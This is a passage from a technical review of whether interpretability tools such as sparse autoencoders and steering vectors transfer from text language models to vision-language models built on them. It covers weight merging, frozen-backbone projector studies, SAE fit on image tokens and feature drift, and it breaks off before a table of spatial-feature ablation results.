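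All the VLMs except LLaVA-1.5 beat their parents, six of the seven in total. Some had trained on GQA, the image dataset that supplied the original questions, and might have memorised the answers. To check this, Qin and colleagues also asked those questions with no description. Accuracy dropped to between 49% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, so memorised answers don't explain the VLMs' advantage.

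The VLMs didn't seem to encode more knowledge about categories than their base language models. When Qin and colleagues asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The exception was Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 Vision, so Llama 3.2 Vision did not process the prompts exactly as Llama 3.1 did.

Qin and colleagues then compared the models' unembeddings, the vectors that convert the final residual stream into a score for each token. For each model, they applied a transformation that brings out category structure and computed how similar every concept was to every other. In every pair of models, the correlation between the two similarity patterns was at least 0.95. This is strong evidence that the concepts kept their relations to one another, but weaker evidence that an SAE or a steering vector can be reused, because rotating every vector in the same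 way would leave the similarities unchanged.

The models did differ when they read whole questions. In Qwen2.5-VL, the similarity between "dog" in the description and "mammal" in the question predicted correct answers better than in Qwen2.5, at most layers. Its final-layer vectors also separated questions with a true category from those with a false one more cleanly. Qin and colleagues conclude that multimodal training improved the use of taxonomic knowledge but left the knowledge itself largely unchanged. However, they ran this analysis on only one pair of models, and it is correlational because they did not alter the vectors to see whether the answers changed.

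They also tested whether the improvement came from pictures. Qwen2.5-VL did better on categories whose members look alike, with a coefficient of 0.52 (standard error 0.19), compared with 0.23 (standard error 0.17) for the text-only Qwen2.5. The gap between the two coefficients is about as large as its uncertainty, so the result is only suggestive.

### Merging a text model's weights into a VLM

Model merging combines the weights of two networks by arithmetic, with no further training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, used it to give VLMs the skills of language models that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematics. They start from a shared parent θ_base and add a share of each descendant's changes:

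θ′ = θ_base + λ(θ_vlm − θ_base) + (1 − λ)(θ_math − θ_base)

Here θ_vlm is the VLM's backbone and θ_math is the mathematics model. The θ_base terms cancel, leaving the weighted average λθ_vlm + (1 − λ)θ_math. The image encoder and projector do not change.

Chen and colleagues merged the 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT with the mathematics model Dart-Math, using λ = 0.9. Both models descend from Llama 3. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.7% on illustrated problems that state most of their information in words, and from 16.0% to 17.4% when the whole question was inside the image. On MathVista, a visual question benchmark, accuracy rose from 25.4% to 28.9% on the mathematical part but fell from 51.7% to 48.7% on the general part. Idefics2 and Qwen2-VL gained little or gave mixed results, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the mathematical text already in those models' training data.

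Chen and colleagues tested which layers mattered by putting Llama's original weights back into LLaVA one attention or MLP block at a time. Accuracy on general visual questions fell most when the block was in an early layer, while accuracy on mathematical questions improved. They then undid the merge one block at a time, and mathematical accuracy dropped mainly from about the fifth layer onwards. They infer that perception sits mostly in early layers and reasoning in later ones. *Training-Free Reasoning and Reflection in MLLMs* (2025) relies on a similar division and varies the mixing weights by layer. If multimodal training makes its most important changes in the early layers, tools for those layers are the most likely to fail, which fits Batra and colleagues' finding that feature directions rotate more there. However, Chen and colleagues' layer results come from a single model and benchmark.

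Merging combines weights entry by entry, so it makes sense only if the same entry has a similar function in both networks. If multimodal training had rotated the VLM's residual stream, the average would mix unrelated numbers. A VLM might still work with 10% of unrelated numbers mixed in, but it would be unlikely to get better at mathematics. Choi and colleagues ran a harder test by averaging the backbones of Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL in equal parts with their text-only counterparts, and text performance got only a little worse. These results suggest that the two backbones remain close in weight space and still use largely the same coordinates, which SAEs and steering vectors depend on.

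Close weights don't guarantee similar behaviour, however. Choi and colleagues added random noise to each weight matrix of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scaled to match the relative size of that matrix's difference from its counterpart in Qwen2.5-VL. The model's IFEval score fell from 72.1 to 10.7, whereas Qwen2.5-VL had lost only 9.6 points. The direction of a weight change therefore matters far more than its size, and a circuit, sparse autoencoder or steering vector still needs to be tested on the VLM even when the two models' weights are close.

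Merging the multimodal model's weights back towards the text model's has not been a reliable fix either. None of the seven merge settings that Choi and colleagues tried recovered the lost IFEval performance, and *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) found that fully restoring the base model's weights sharply reduced accuracy on images. Further training on text alone has had better results. *Magistral* (2025) reports that reasoning about images improved when Mistral's developers trained multimodal models this way.

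### Scores and mechanisms

Two models can get almost the same score while passing different prompts. InternVL3.5 scores only 1.8 points below Qwen3-8B on IFEval, but Choi and colleagues counted 43 prompts that only the text model passed and 33 that only the VLM passed, so the outcome changed on about one prompt in seven.

Internal changes can be larger still. Many attention heads put most of their attention on one early token, called an attention sink, which absorbs attention that isn't needed elsewhere. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, LLaVA-OneVision's parent, the sink typically receives about 81% of a head's attention in the late layers, a lead of 1.44 in log-odds. Choi and colleagues estimate that this lead shifted by a median of 2.53 between parent and VLM, enough to erase it. Yet LLaVA-OneVision's BoolQ score changed by only 0.1 points, so a circuit that relied on the sink could have changed a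 lot without affecting that score.

Choi and colleagues argue that damage to the sink causes the losses on tests with strict output rules. Ranking their six main pairs by the sink's strength in the text model gives almost the same order as ranking them by IFEval loss, with a correlation of 0.97. But in their own 3-billion-parameter experiment, IFEval fell from 59.9 to 36.8 in the first 1,000 steps of image training while the sink became slightly stronger, which does not fit this account well.

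A change in writing habits could happen that quickly. In some of the IFEval failures, the model ended an essay too early or left off the last words of a required phrase. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) tested the effect of style by rewriting the visual training examples in the language model's own style. VLMs trained on the rewritten examples scored higher on two conversation benchmarks than VLMs trained on the originals, so style accounts for at least part of the loss.

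Programming test scores can also exaggerate the damage. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, one version of LLaVA-OneVision solved none of the HumanEval+ problems, even with ten attempts at each, though its parent had solved 93.4%. Another version lost only 4.4 points on MBPP, so the zero more likely reflects answers in a form the test could not run than a total loss of programming ability. Qwen2-VL-72B could still solve the HumanEval+ problems, but less reliably than its parent. It solved 47.7% on the first attempt, compared with 72.5% for its parent, and 96.7% within ten attempts, compared with 93.4%.

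Kim and colleagues recovered much of LLaVA-1.5's lost accuracy without changing its weights. They trained a small module that converts a written question into artificial image vectors and feeds them to LLaVA. They report that accuracy on their exam questions rose from 39.8% to 62.2%, above Vicuna's 53.9%. The module had trained on 2,000 questions from the same sources, which may have taught it the format but could hardly have taught it all the facts needed to answer the exam questions. Most of that knowledge was probably still in LLaVA's weights, although LLaVA may not retrieve it with the same attention heads and MLPs as Vicuna.

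## Experiments that keep the language model frozen

If a VLM's language model is frozen, the base model's SAE fits text-only prompts exactly as before, so any worse fit on image tokens must come from the image tokens themselves. Several research groups have trained small VLMs this way to study how a text model handles images.

### What a frozen language model can do with a picture

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo, Castricato and colleagues reduced the projector to a single matrix. Their method, LiMBeR, multiplies the output of a frozen image encoder by this matrix and places the result before a text prompt for GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. They trained only the matrix, on image captioning, and compared three encoders. CLIP was trained on images with full captions, NF-ResNet50 on images with category labels, and BEIT on images alone.

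With CLIP as the image encoder, the captions scored 43.9 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. A model with the same encoder and language model scored 38.7, even though its training had also updated the encoder, as well as adapters inside GPT-J. The BEIT version scored 18.9, compared with 4.4 for an untrained BEIT. It named the right animal in only 13% of animal pictures, compared with 59% for CLIP, but its wrong answers were about as close to the right animal as CLIP's. Merullo and colleagues conclude that language models and image encoders organise concepts in similar enough ways for a linear map to connect them. GPT-J evidently had most of what it needed to describe pictures before it received any, though the captions alone can't show which parts of GPT-J produced them.

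Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked for those parts in the BEIT version. They first checked whether the matrix itself turned images into words. For each image vector they found the five nearest tokens in GPT-J's embedding table, and these tokens described the image no better than the tokens nearest to random vectors. The translation into language therefore seemed to happen inside GPT-J, and they searched its MLP neurons for it. They scored each neuron k for a caption word c as

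g = Z_k · ∂y_c/∂Z_k

where Z_k is the neuron's input before its activation function and y_c is the output score of the word. The product roughly estimates how much the word's score depends on the neuron. Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when it fires, and passing that vector through the unembedding shows which words it favours. One neuron in layer 14, for instance, fires on image patches that show horses and favours words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

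Switching off 6,400 of the top-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of GPT-J's total, cut the probability of the caption word by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had little effect. This is good causal evidence that neurons formed in text training also serve image captioning. But these experiments measured responses to images, so they don't show whether the horse neuron also fires on the written word "horse".

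Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, compared weights across whole networks, mainly with a frozen Vicuna. They ranked the weights by combining each weight's size with the strength of its inputs, and kept the highest-ranked 50% or 70%. The sets kept for two image question benchmarks overlapped by 0.69, measured as shared weights divided by all weights in either set. The overlap between image questions and plain text captions was 0.65. Some of this overlap is expected, because two random sets would overlap by 0.33 if each kept half the weights and by 0.54 if each kept 70%, and the ranking includes weight size, which is the same for every input. In a better test, they deleted 30% of the weights using a ranking from one kind of input and then ran the model on another. Performance fell only slightly, so images and text don't seem to depend on largely separate sets of weights.

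### Running text SAEs on image tokens

A shared neuron or weight doesn't guarantee that a text SAE can describe the residual stream at image tokens. Venhoff and colleagues tested whether one can, using a model in which they trained only a linear projector between CLIP ViT-L/14 and a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it. Training took one pass through 595,000 captioned images and three passes through 665,000 instruction examples. The model was usable but weak, with 72.6% accuracy on POPE, which asks whether an object is present in a picture. The first LLaVA scored 69.2% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 87%.

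The 256 image tokens came before the question and received nothing from it, so any language features active there must come from the image and the model's processing of it. At each layer ℓ, Venhoff and colleagues ran the matching Gemma Scope SAE on the N image vectors v_i and computed

E_ℓ = (1/N) Σ ‖v_i − SAE_ℓ(v_i)‖²

S_ℓ = (1/d) · (1/N) Σ ‖f_ℓ(v_i)‖₀

E_ℓ is the average squared reconstruction error, and S_ℓ is the average share of the SAE's d features that are active, both computed on 5,000 examples.

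For a third measure, Venhoff and colleagues tested whether the active features were related to the image in 1,000 examples. They discarded features that fired on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the text data used to label the features. They then gave GPT-4o the written descriptions of the three strongest remaining features across all image tokens. An example counted as a match if at least one description strongly fitted something in the image.

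For comparison, they wrote a text-only version of each example, with the reference answer followed by the question, and ran it through Gemma-2-2b-it. The SAEs were trained on the model before its chat tuning, and this mismatch affects both the text baseline and the image inputs.

The SAEs reconstructed image tokens badly in the early layers, where too many features were active and few had matching descriptions. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues interpret this as visual information gradually mapping onto the language model's features, and suggest that the encoder's output is poorly matched to the early layers.

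### Why the early layers fit badly

The misfit in the early layers may come partly from vector length. If an SAE misses 20% of the variance in two vectors and one is twice as long, the longer one has four times the squared error. Shukor and Cord found that image tokens were much longer than text tokens in the first layers of their frozen LLaVA-style models. Venhoff and colleagues report raw error rather than FVU, which would have corrected for most of length's effect on error. Longer vectors also push more features above their thresholds, which would raise S_ℓ. Length is unlikely to explain all of the misfit, because the description match was also low in the early layers, and it depends mainly on which features rank highest.

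Early image tokens may instead resemble text from a different depth. For *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained projectors for nine pairs of frozen models, each joining a language model (OLMo, Qwen2 or Llama 3) to a vision encoder (CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2). CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions, while DINOv2 learned from images alone. The researchers also ran about 3 million short scene descriptions through each language model and stored vectors for words in context at eight depths. For each image token, they then found the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity.

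An image token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that any of the five words fitted the image patch or the wider picture. In almost all the pairs, 60% to 85% of image tokens were interpretable at every layer. The criterion is lenient, since a word could count even if it named something elsewhere in the picture. But GPT-5 accepted less than 25% of early image tokens when the candidate words came from the unembedding, so leniency doesn't explain the result. Krojer and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human annotators on 1,020 cases and found 84% agreement.

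Image tokens in early layers were usually closest to text vectors from the middle of the network. In OLMo with SigLIP, image tokens at the input were mostly closest to words at layer 8. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, image tokens at every depth were closest to words at layer 16. This could explain much of the early misfit in Gemma, because a layer 2 SAE was trained on text at layer 2, while the image tokens there may look more like text from layer 8 or 16. Neither group tested this idea by running a middle-layer SAE on image tokens from early layers.

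These results also help explain why Schwettmann and colleagues found no words in the projector's output. They compared image vectors with the embedding table, which holds words without context. However, high cosine similarity to a word in context is a weaker condition than a good SAE reconstruction. The closest of several million text vectors can share a topic with an image token but leave most of its content unexplained.

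The fit might improve with depth because of what the layers add to the residual stream. An image token starts as the projector's output, which can point in directions that text never uses, but everything the layers add to it comes from the language model's own components. Shukor and Cord found that image and text vectors stay far apart in the residual stream but are more alike in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. As those outputs accumulate, directions that text uses would make up a larger share of the total. This account fits the late convergence in Gemma, but it also predicts some convergence in every frozen model, which did not appear in a later experiment.

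### Gemma converges and Llama does not

Kravets and colleagues repeated the measurements with three frozen language models and three image encoders, again using a linear projector. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, image tokens fitted the text SAEs only in the later layers, as in the earlier study. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they didn't fit at any layer. Reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed high, and the match rate stayed low.

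Kravets and colleagues suggest that Llama's internal space is harder for a projector to reach than Gemma's. But their comparison changes the SAEs as well as the language model, since the Gemma models use Gemma Scope and Llama uses Llama Scope. The Llama SAEs might work less well on unfamiliar vectors. The projectors may also have been poor. Without any added constraint, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model surprisingly scored lower on GQA than the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with each of the three encoders.

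Krojer and colleagues' results are some evidence that Llama models can represent images in language-like terms. Their Llama 3 pairs had interpretable image tokens at every layer, although they used the original Llama 3 and a three-layer projector. Throughout the network, the image tokens in those pairs were closest to text representations from one fixed layer. An SAE matched to each layer would then fit the image tokens badly at most depths but should fit better near that fixed layer. Kravets and colleagues did not observe this improvement. The safest reading is that late convergence is a result about Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, and other model families need to be tested separately.

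### Training the projector to fit the SAE

Kravets and colleagues then changed the training so that image tokens would fit the text SAEs. Their method, VISTA, adds a reconstruction penalty to the usual loss for predicting the answer:

L_total = L_CE + L_SAE

L_SAE = (1/|M|) Σ_(ℓ in M) ‖SAE_ℓ(e_ℓ) − e_ℓ‖²

Here L_CE is the answer loss, e_ℓ is an image token's vector at layer ℓ, and M is the set of layers where the penalty applies (the first five). The language model, the SAEs and the image encoder stay frozen, so training can reduce the penalty only by changing the projector.

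With the penalty, image tokens matched text from the first layer onward in reconstruction error and number of active features, in both Llama and Gemma. The average match rate across layers for Gemma-2-2B with DINOv2 roughly tripled, to 0.63. It was 0.58 on 500 sketches, paintings, clip art and similar images, even though the projector had trained mostly on photographs. The average reconstruction error on these images was 6.49, compared with 6.92 for text.

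The penalty's effect on ordinary performance depended on the language model and encoder. The table gives scores without the penalty and then with it. LLaVA-Bench grades open-ended answers about images. The POPE column gives F1, which is lowered by both false claims that an object is present and missed objects.

| Language model | Image encoder | GQA | POPE | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | DINOv2 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 72.5 → 74.9 | 39.2 → 41.1 |
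| Gemma-2-2B | CLIP | 43.0 → 41.0 | 80.2 → 75.1 | 38.6 → 34.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DINOv2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.0 → 82.0 | 41.0 → 44.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CLIP | 49.6 → 44.2 | 82.5 → 77.0 | 43.9 → 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DINOv2 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 78.5 → 83.3 | 36.6 → 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CLIP | 41.3 → 44.5 | 76.5 → 79.6 | 40.9 → 44.1 |

With the penalty, Llama improved on every measure, including by more than 10 points on GQA with DINOv2. Kravets and colleagues describe the penalty as a useful regulariser for this model. The unconstrained Llama model was weak, so the penalty may also have improved a projector that ordinary training had trained poorly. Gemma with CLIP got worse on all three tests at both sizes.

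Fitting image vectors to a language model can also make visual detail harder to recover. In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) joined a frozen DINOv2 to a frozen Vicuna and tested the image representation before and after adapting it to language. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 65.5% on spatial relations and from 66.6% to 59.8% on object recognition. SAVERA learns a new sparse encoder for images and text together rather than reusing an SAE from the base language model, so its good captioning results are not evidence that text features transfer.

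VISTA's low reconstruction error isn't strong evidence of transfer either, because the projector was trained to lower it. An SAE can reconstruct a vector well whenever a few decoder directions add up to it, whatever those directions stand for in text. A projector could in principle represent cats with a feature for legal terms and still get a low error. The answer loss makes such a mismatch less likely, since the frozen language model must still be able to describe the cat, but it doesn't rule it out. The error would also fall if the projector only learned to output vectors closer in length to those from text.

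The match rate measures meaning more directly, but it relies on an LLM judge. A match requires only one suitable description out of three, and a vague label can suit many pictures. Neither Venhoff and colleagues nor Kravets and colleagues report a check against human judgements, or a control that pairs an image's features with a different image. Schwettmann and colleagues ran such a mismatched control for their neurons. The words favoured by a picture's top neurons scored 23.4 on CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well text fits an image, while words from mismatched pictures scored 21.7. This suggests that mismatched descriptions can score quite well, so a match rate is hard to interpret without such a control. The threefold rise is more informative than the rate because the same kind of judge scored both versions.

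### Removing and replacing one object

Kravets and colleagues also tested whether the text features had the expected effect on the model's answers. They chose 100 photographs in which the target object filled 2% to 30% of the image, and used human-drawn boxes to find the image tokens that covered it. To remove the object, they subtracted 10 times its decoder direction from those tokens. To replace it, they added 10 times the direction of another object. They made these changes in the first three layers of the Gemma models and the first two of Llama.

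An LLM judge compared the new description with the original. It gave 0 if the edit failed, 1 if the edit worked but the description also introduced details that weren't in the image, and 2 if it worked without introducing such details. A successful replacement had to mention the new object and leave out the old one. The table shows the average score without the SAE penalty and then with it.

| Language model | Image encoder | Removal | Replacement |
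|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | DINOv2 | 0.22 → 1.43 | 0.06 → 1.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DINOv2 | 0.22 → 1.46 | 0.04 → 1.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DINOv2 | 0.00 → 1.29 | 0.02 → 1.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CLIP | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.38 → 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CLIP | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CLIP | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.02 → 0.18 |

With DINOv2, the intervention almost always failed without the penalty and usually worked with it. The Gemma-2-2B version also beat steering with SAEs trained on the image encoder's own activations, which scored at most 1.06 for removal and 0.99 for replacement.

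With CLIP, the edits mostly failed even after the penalty, and in Gemma-2-2B the scores went down. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to where the features activate. In Gemma-2-2B with DINOv2, the image token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the object's box 93% of the time. With CLIP, the figure was 20%, so a feature for "cat" often activated most strongly on a patch that contained no cat. Editing the patches that cover the cat then misses much of the information about it. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, so the DINOv2 results may be weak evidence about local edits in models like it.

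The replacement results are better evidence for shared meaning than the removal results. A removal counts as successful if the object's name disappears, which could happen because the edit damaged the patches. In one example, removing the cat from a picture of a cat on a couch made the model describe a person on the couch. A replacement counts as successful only if the model names the new object, and damage alone would rarely produce the right name. For the same picture, adding the "dog" direction made the model describe a dog on a couch with a pillow.

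The failures without the penalty are harder to interpret because Kravets and colleagues used a steering strength of 10 in both conditions. If unconstrained image tokens have larger norms, as in Shukor and Cord's models, steering at the same strength changes them proportionally less. Some of the gap between 0.06 and 1.46 could therefore arise because the strength was too low for the unconstrained model. A fair comparison would tune the strength separately for each model.

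Kravets and colleagues also checked whether adding a "dog" direction anywhere would make the model write about dogs, regardless of what it had taken from the picture. For the couch picture, they applied the cat-to-dog change to the text tokens instead of the image tokens. The model still mentioned the cat, but described it beside a dog playing in the grass, with no couch. This suggests that the edits to image tokens changed how the model represented that part of the picture, though the comparison covers only one image.

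## Comparing feature dictionaries before and after multimodal training

When developers train a VLM's backbone, both the changed weights and the image information alter the activations that a text model's SAE receives. Some researchers have still applied the SAE unchanged. Others have continued training it on the VLM and measured how far each feature moved, or trained a new SAE on the VLM.

### Using the text model's SAE unchanged

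Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested whether Gemma Scope features could classify images inside PaliGemma 2. They used pictures of everyday objects in 100 classes (the CIFAR-100 dataset), 102 kinds of flower and 20 Indian dishes. For each picture and its accompanying text, they ran the SAE at every token and added up the feature activations:

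F = Σ_t f_t

They set each entry of F to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, then trained a logistic regression classifier on the resulting lists. They call the results promising but preliminary.

Even excellent accuracy would be weak evidence that the features transfer. The classifier learns its own weight for every feature, so it can succeed with features that no longer match their labels, as long as they carry information about the picture. A long list of thresholded random directions would also carry a good deal of this information. The activations themselves contain plenty of it. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the average image-token activation in LLaVA-NeXT, without an SAE. These classifiers recognised the 1,000 ImageNet classes about as well as classifiers built on modern image encoders.

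Two controls would make the PaliGemma 2 test more informative. A classifier on the raw activations would show what information the SAE loses, and a random dictionary would show whether the directions learned from text matter. Gallifant and colleagues compared the SAE with raw activations and word counts on their text tasks, but they describe no such baseline for images and no random dictionary for either kind of task.

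They also ran a smaller test that does use the feature labels, with Intel's VLM LLaVA-Gemma and SAEs trained on the first-generation Gemma 2B. For each CIFAR-100 class, they counted how many of 100 images activated each feature, leaving out features that fired on more than 1,000 images overall. At layer 0, a leading feature for dolphins had a label about cooking recipes and server deployment. At layer 10, the leading feature concerned underwater animals and marine research, and it fired on 88 of the 100 dolphin images. This resembles the late convergence that Venhoff and colleagues found with a frozen Gemma.

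A few of the matches in deeper layers are odd. At layer 12, a feature for cloud computing fired on 89 of 100 photographs of clouds. The picture probably leads the model towards the word "cloud", and the feature responds to the word in any of its senses. If so, the feature still works as it did in the text model, but its label is wrong for the picture. Gallifant and colleagues give these as examples and don't measure how often the labels fit overall.

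Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *debiaSAE*, used Gemma Scope features to steer the 10-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2, which is built on Gemma-2-9B. They picked 12 features whose labels mention fairness, gender equality or gender roles at work. They tested the model on VisoGender, where it must choose the caption with the right pronoun for a picture of someone doing a job. In a harder version, the question includes the wrong gender. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy before and after steering for the 224-pixel and 448-pixel versions of the model.

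| Test | 224-pixel model | 448-pixel model |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 58.2 → 69.2 | 54.6 → 70.9 |
| Two people | 61.7 → 64.9 | 57.1 → 65.8 |
| One person, misleading question | 52.4 → 67.8 | 50.7 → 62.1 |
| Two people, misleading question | 50.1 → 55.3 | 49.0 → 53.5 |

A single feature, labelled "terms related to gender dynamics and equity", gave the best result in seven of the eight tests, but the best strength was −40 in three of them and +40 in the other four. If the direction still had its labelled meaning, steering one way along it should help and steering the other way should hurt. Steering also sometimes overshot. On the misleading two-person questions, the smaller-image model went from far more accurate on men to far more accurate on women.

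These are also the best of many results. Sasse and colleagues tried 12 features, five ways of applying them and a range of strengths, and VisoGender has no separate set of images for choosing among these settings. The one-person percentages are consistent with a test of 227 images, where sampling error is about 3 points. Luck could therefore explain some of the smaller gains but probably not a rise of 16 points, so the steering most likely had an effect. Without a random direction of the same strength for comparison, it is unclear whether the effect came from what the feature means in Gemma. The only alternative Sasse and colleagues tried was prompting the model to be fair, which changed nothing.

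The hope that text SAEs would still work after multimodal training came partly from research on chat tuning. According to Batra and colleagues' summary of *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), most features of a base model's SAE stay aligned after fine-tuning and only a small share changes much. Chat tuning changes the weights but the input is still text, so the finding gives some reason to expect transfer on text-only prompts and much less on image tokens.

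### Continuing the SAE's training on the VLM

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) studied LLaVA-MORE with stage-wise model diffing, a method Bricken and colleagues introduced for text models in 2024. Batra and colleagues later extended the work to PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B under the name MMDiff. The two papers have nearly the same authors and share many of their LLaVA-MORE results, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

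The researchers first run the VLM on 50,000 image-question pairs from VQAv2, a set of short questions about photographs, and save the residual stream after each layer. They then train a warm-started SAE for each layer on the saved activations. A token mask determines which positions count towards the loss. With a text-only mask, for example, the SAE learns to reconstruct only the activations at text tokens.

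The table gives the results for LLaVA-MORE after this training.

| Tokens in the loss | Starting point | Mean FVU across layers | Highest FVU | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Llama Scope | 0.005 | 0.037 | 3.2 million |
| Image only | Llama Scope | 0.037 | 0.123 | 28.4 million |
| Full sequence | Llama Scope | 0.032 | 0.123 | 31.6 million |
| Full sequence | Random weights | 0.050 | 0.198 | 31.6 million |

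Starting the SAE from Llama Scope's weights clearly helped, leaving about a third less variance unexplained than a random start trained on the same tokens. But the random start still explained 95% of the variance, so an SAE doesn't need to start from the text model's features to reconstruct a VLM's activations well.

The text FVU of 0.005 seems too low to be typical of text. The Gemma Scope SAEs mentioned earlier, with a similar number of active features, left 19% to 23% of the variance unexplained on Wikipedia. Here, the 3.2 million text tokens come from 50,000 examples, which is 64 per example. VQAv2 questions are a few words long, so most of those 64 tokens are probably the fixed wording of the prompt, which is easy to learn. A few positions with very large activations could also lower the FVU, because they would dominate the variance.

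Neither paper reports the FVU before any further training, which would be the most useful number for anyone who wants to reuse an SAE. Naghashyar and colleagues mention only that the text-only SAEs began with slightly higher error in the first few layers and adapted very quickly. That is encouraging, but comparing the unchanged SAE's FVU on LLaVA-MORE and on Llama 3.1, using the same questions, would provide much better evidence. Neither team ran the VLM on prompts without an image, which would have separated the effect of changed weights from that of image information.

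### How far the features moved

Both teams measure each feature's change by the cosine between its old and new decoder directions, using the text-only SAEs. They call a feature "adapted" if its cosine is in the lowest 25% and it is active enough on the VQAv2 examples. The activity measure is

E_v(f) = E[h_f²]

where h_f is the feature's activation. They name this quantity visual energy, which is misleading. As Naghashyar and colleagues explain in an appendix, they compute it on text tokens, so a feature that responds only to words in the question can score highly.

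By this definition, about 5% of features are adapted in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5-2B. These shares can't be used to judge how much each language model changed, because the lowest quarter always contains a quarter of the features, even if every feature has barely moved. Each share counts only the features in that quarter that were also active, so it can only be between 0% and 25%.

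For PaliGemma 2, Batra and colleagues also compared each new direction with every direction in the old dictionary. They classified the 16,384 features in each of 26 layers as follows.

| Type of feature | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 96.41% | 410,709 |
| Rotated in place | 3.36% | 14,295 |
| Moved to another feature's position | 0.00% | 0 |
| Emergent, with no good match in the old dictionary | 0.23% | 971 |

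This seems to conflict with the figure of 20%. PaliGemma 2 has about 85,000 adapted features, but only about 15,000 features fall outside the preserved group, so more than 80% of the adapted features must count as preserved. Batra and colleagues don't give the threshold for "preserved", so the 96.41% is hard to interpret too. In PaliGemma 2, the cut-off for the lowest quarter is a cosine of 0.881, at which the old direction already leaves more than a fifth of the feature's variance unexplained.

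The method is also biased towards finding that features were preserved. Each feature starts at its old direction and moves in small steps through a fairly short training run. Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, and training that starts from the old dictionary tends to end at one close to it. A feature that never fires gets no update to its decoder direction, so it counts as preserved without being tested. Roughly half the features had zero visual energy, which suggests this could be common, at least in LLaVA-MORE.

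Finding no features that changed position is especially weak evidence. Batra and colleagues repeated the SAE training on PaliGemma 2 for eight layers with a different random seed and data order. Between the two runs, 0.44% of features had their best match at a different position. The definitions may differ slightly, but features appear to change position more often between two runs on the same VLM than between the text SAE and the VLM SAE. The most likely reason is that each run stays close to its starting point.

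Some of the rotation could be noise. Repeating the training gave a mean cosine of 0.93 between the two runs' versions of the same feature, an angle of about 22 degrees. The cut-off for counting a feature as adapted is 0.881, or 28 degrees. If each run finds the same underlying direction plus independent noise, its cosine with that direction is about √0.93, or 0.96. A feature whose true cosine with its old direction is 0.91 would then measure about 0.88 and count as adapted. Individual features vary a lot around this average. The ten spatial features that Batra and colleagues study most closely had a mean cosine of 0.98 between runs, so noise doesn't explain their rotation.

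Even reproducible rotation could come from a change in the training data rather than in the model. The Gemma Scope SAEs were first trained on general text, but their further training uses short questions about photographs. An SAE's features would probably rotate somewhat if it were further trained on Gemma 2's own activations for those same questions, with no VLM involved. Only rotation beyond that amount would be due to multimodal training. Naghashyar and colleagues note that stage-wise diffing can separate changes in the model from changes in the data, but neither they nor Batra and colleagues report this control.

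Decoder cosines also leave out the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, so a feature could keep its direction but start responding to different inputs. Both teams asked GPT-4o-mini to describe features from the examples that activated them most. One feature in LLaVA-MORE, for example, fired on questions about which way something is facing. Neither team compared these descriptions with the features' labels in Llama 3.1, which would have directly tested whether the old labels still apply.

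### Finding and removing spatial features

To find features for a particular skill, Batra and colleagues compare how often each one fires on different questions. For spatial reasoning, they contrast ordinary VQAv2 questions with those containing words such as "left" or "behind". Let p_base and p_target be the shares of tokens on which a feature fires in the two sets. A feature becomes a candidate if p_target is at least 0.05 higher and the odds ratio

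OR = [p_target / (1 − p_target)] / [p_base / (1 − p_base)]

is at least 3. A feature that fires on 2% of ordinary tokens and 10% of spatial ones has an odds ratio of 5.4 and a gap of 0.08, so it qualifies.

Such a feature might simply detect the word "left", so the researchers replace the question with a neutral prompt, such as a request to describe how the items are arranged, and keep the feature only if it still fires. Finally, they keep only features in the adapted set, which leaves 711 spatial features in LLaVA-MORE and about 1,400 in PaliGemma 2. For InternVL3.5-2B, they estimate about 2,800 from a sample of 400.

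They then remove a feature's direction v, scaled to length 1, from the model's vectors:

y ← y − (yᵀv)v

The term yᵀv measures how far the vector y extends along v, and subtracting that part removes the v direction from y. This subtraction is applied at every layer to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, but only at text tokens. The main test is VSR, in which the model decides whether a statement about the positions of objects in a picture is true. Each feature is tested on the VSR examples with the relation that activates it most. The table shows the results of removing the top features one at a time.

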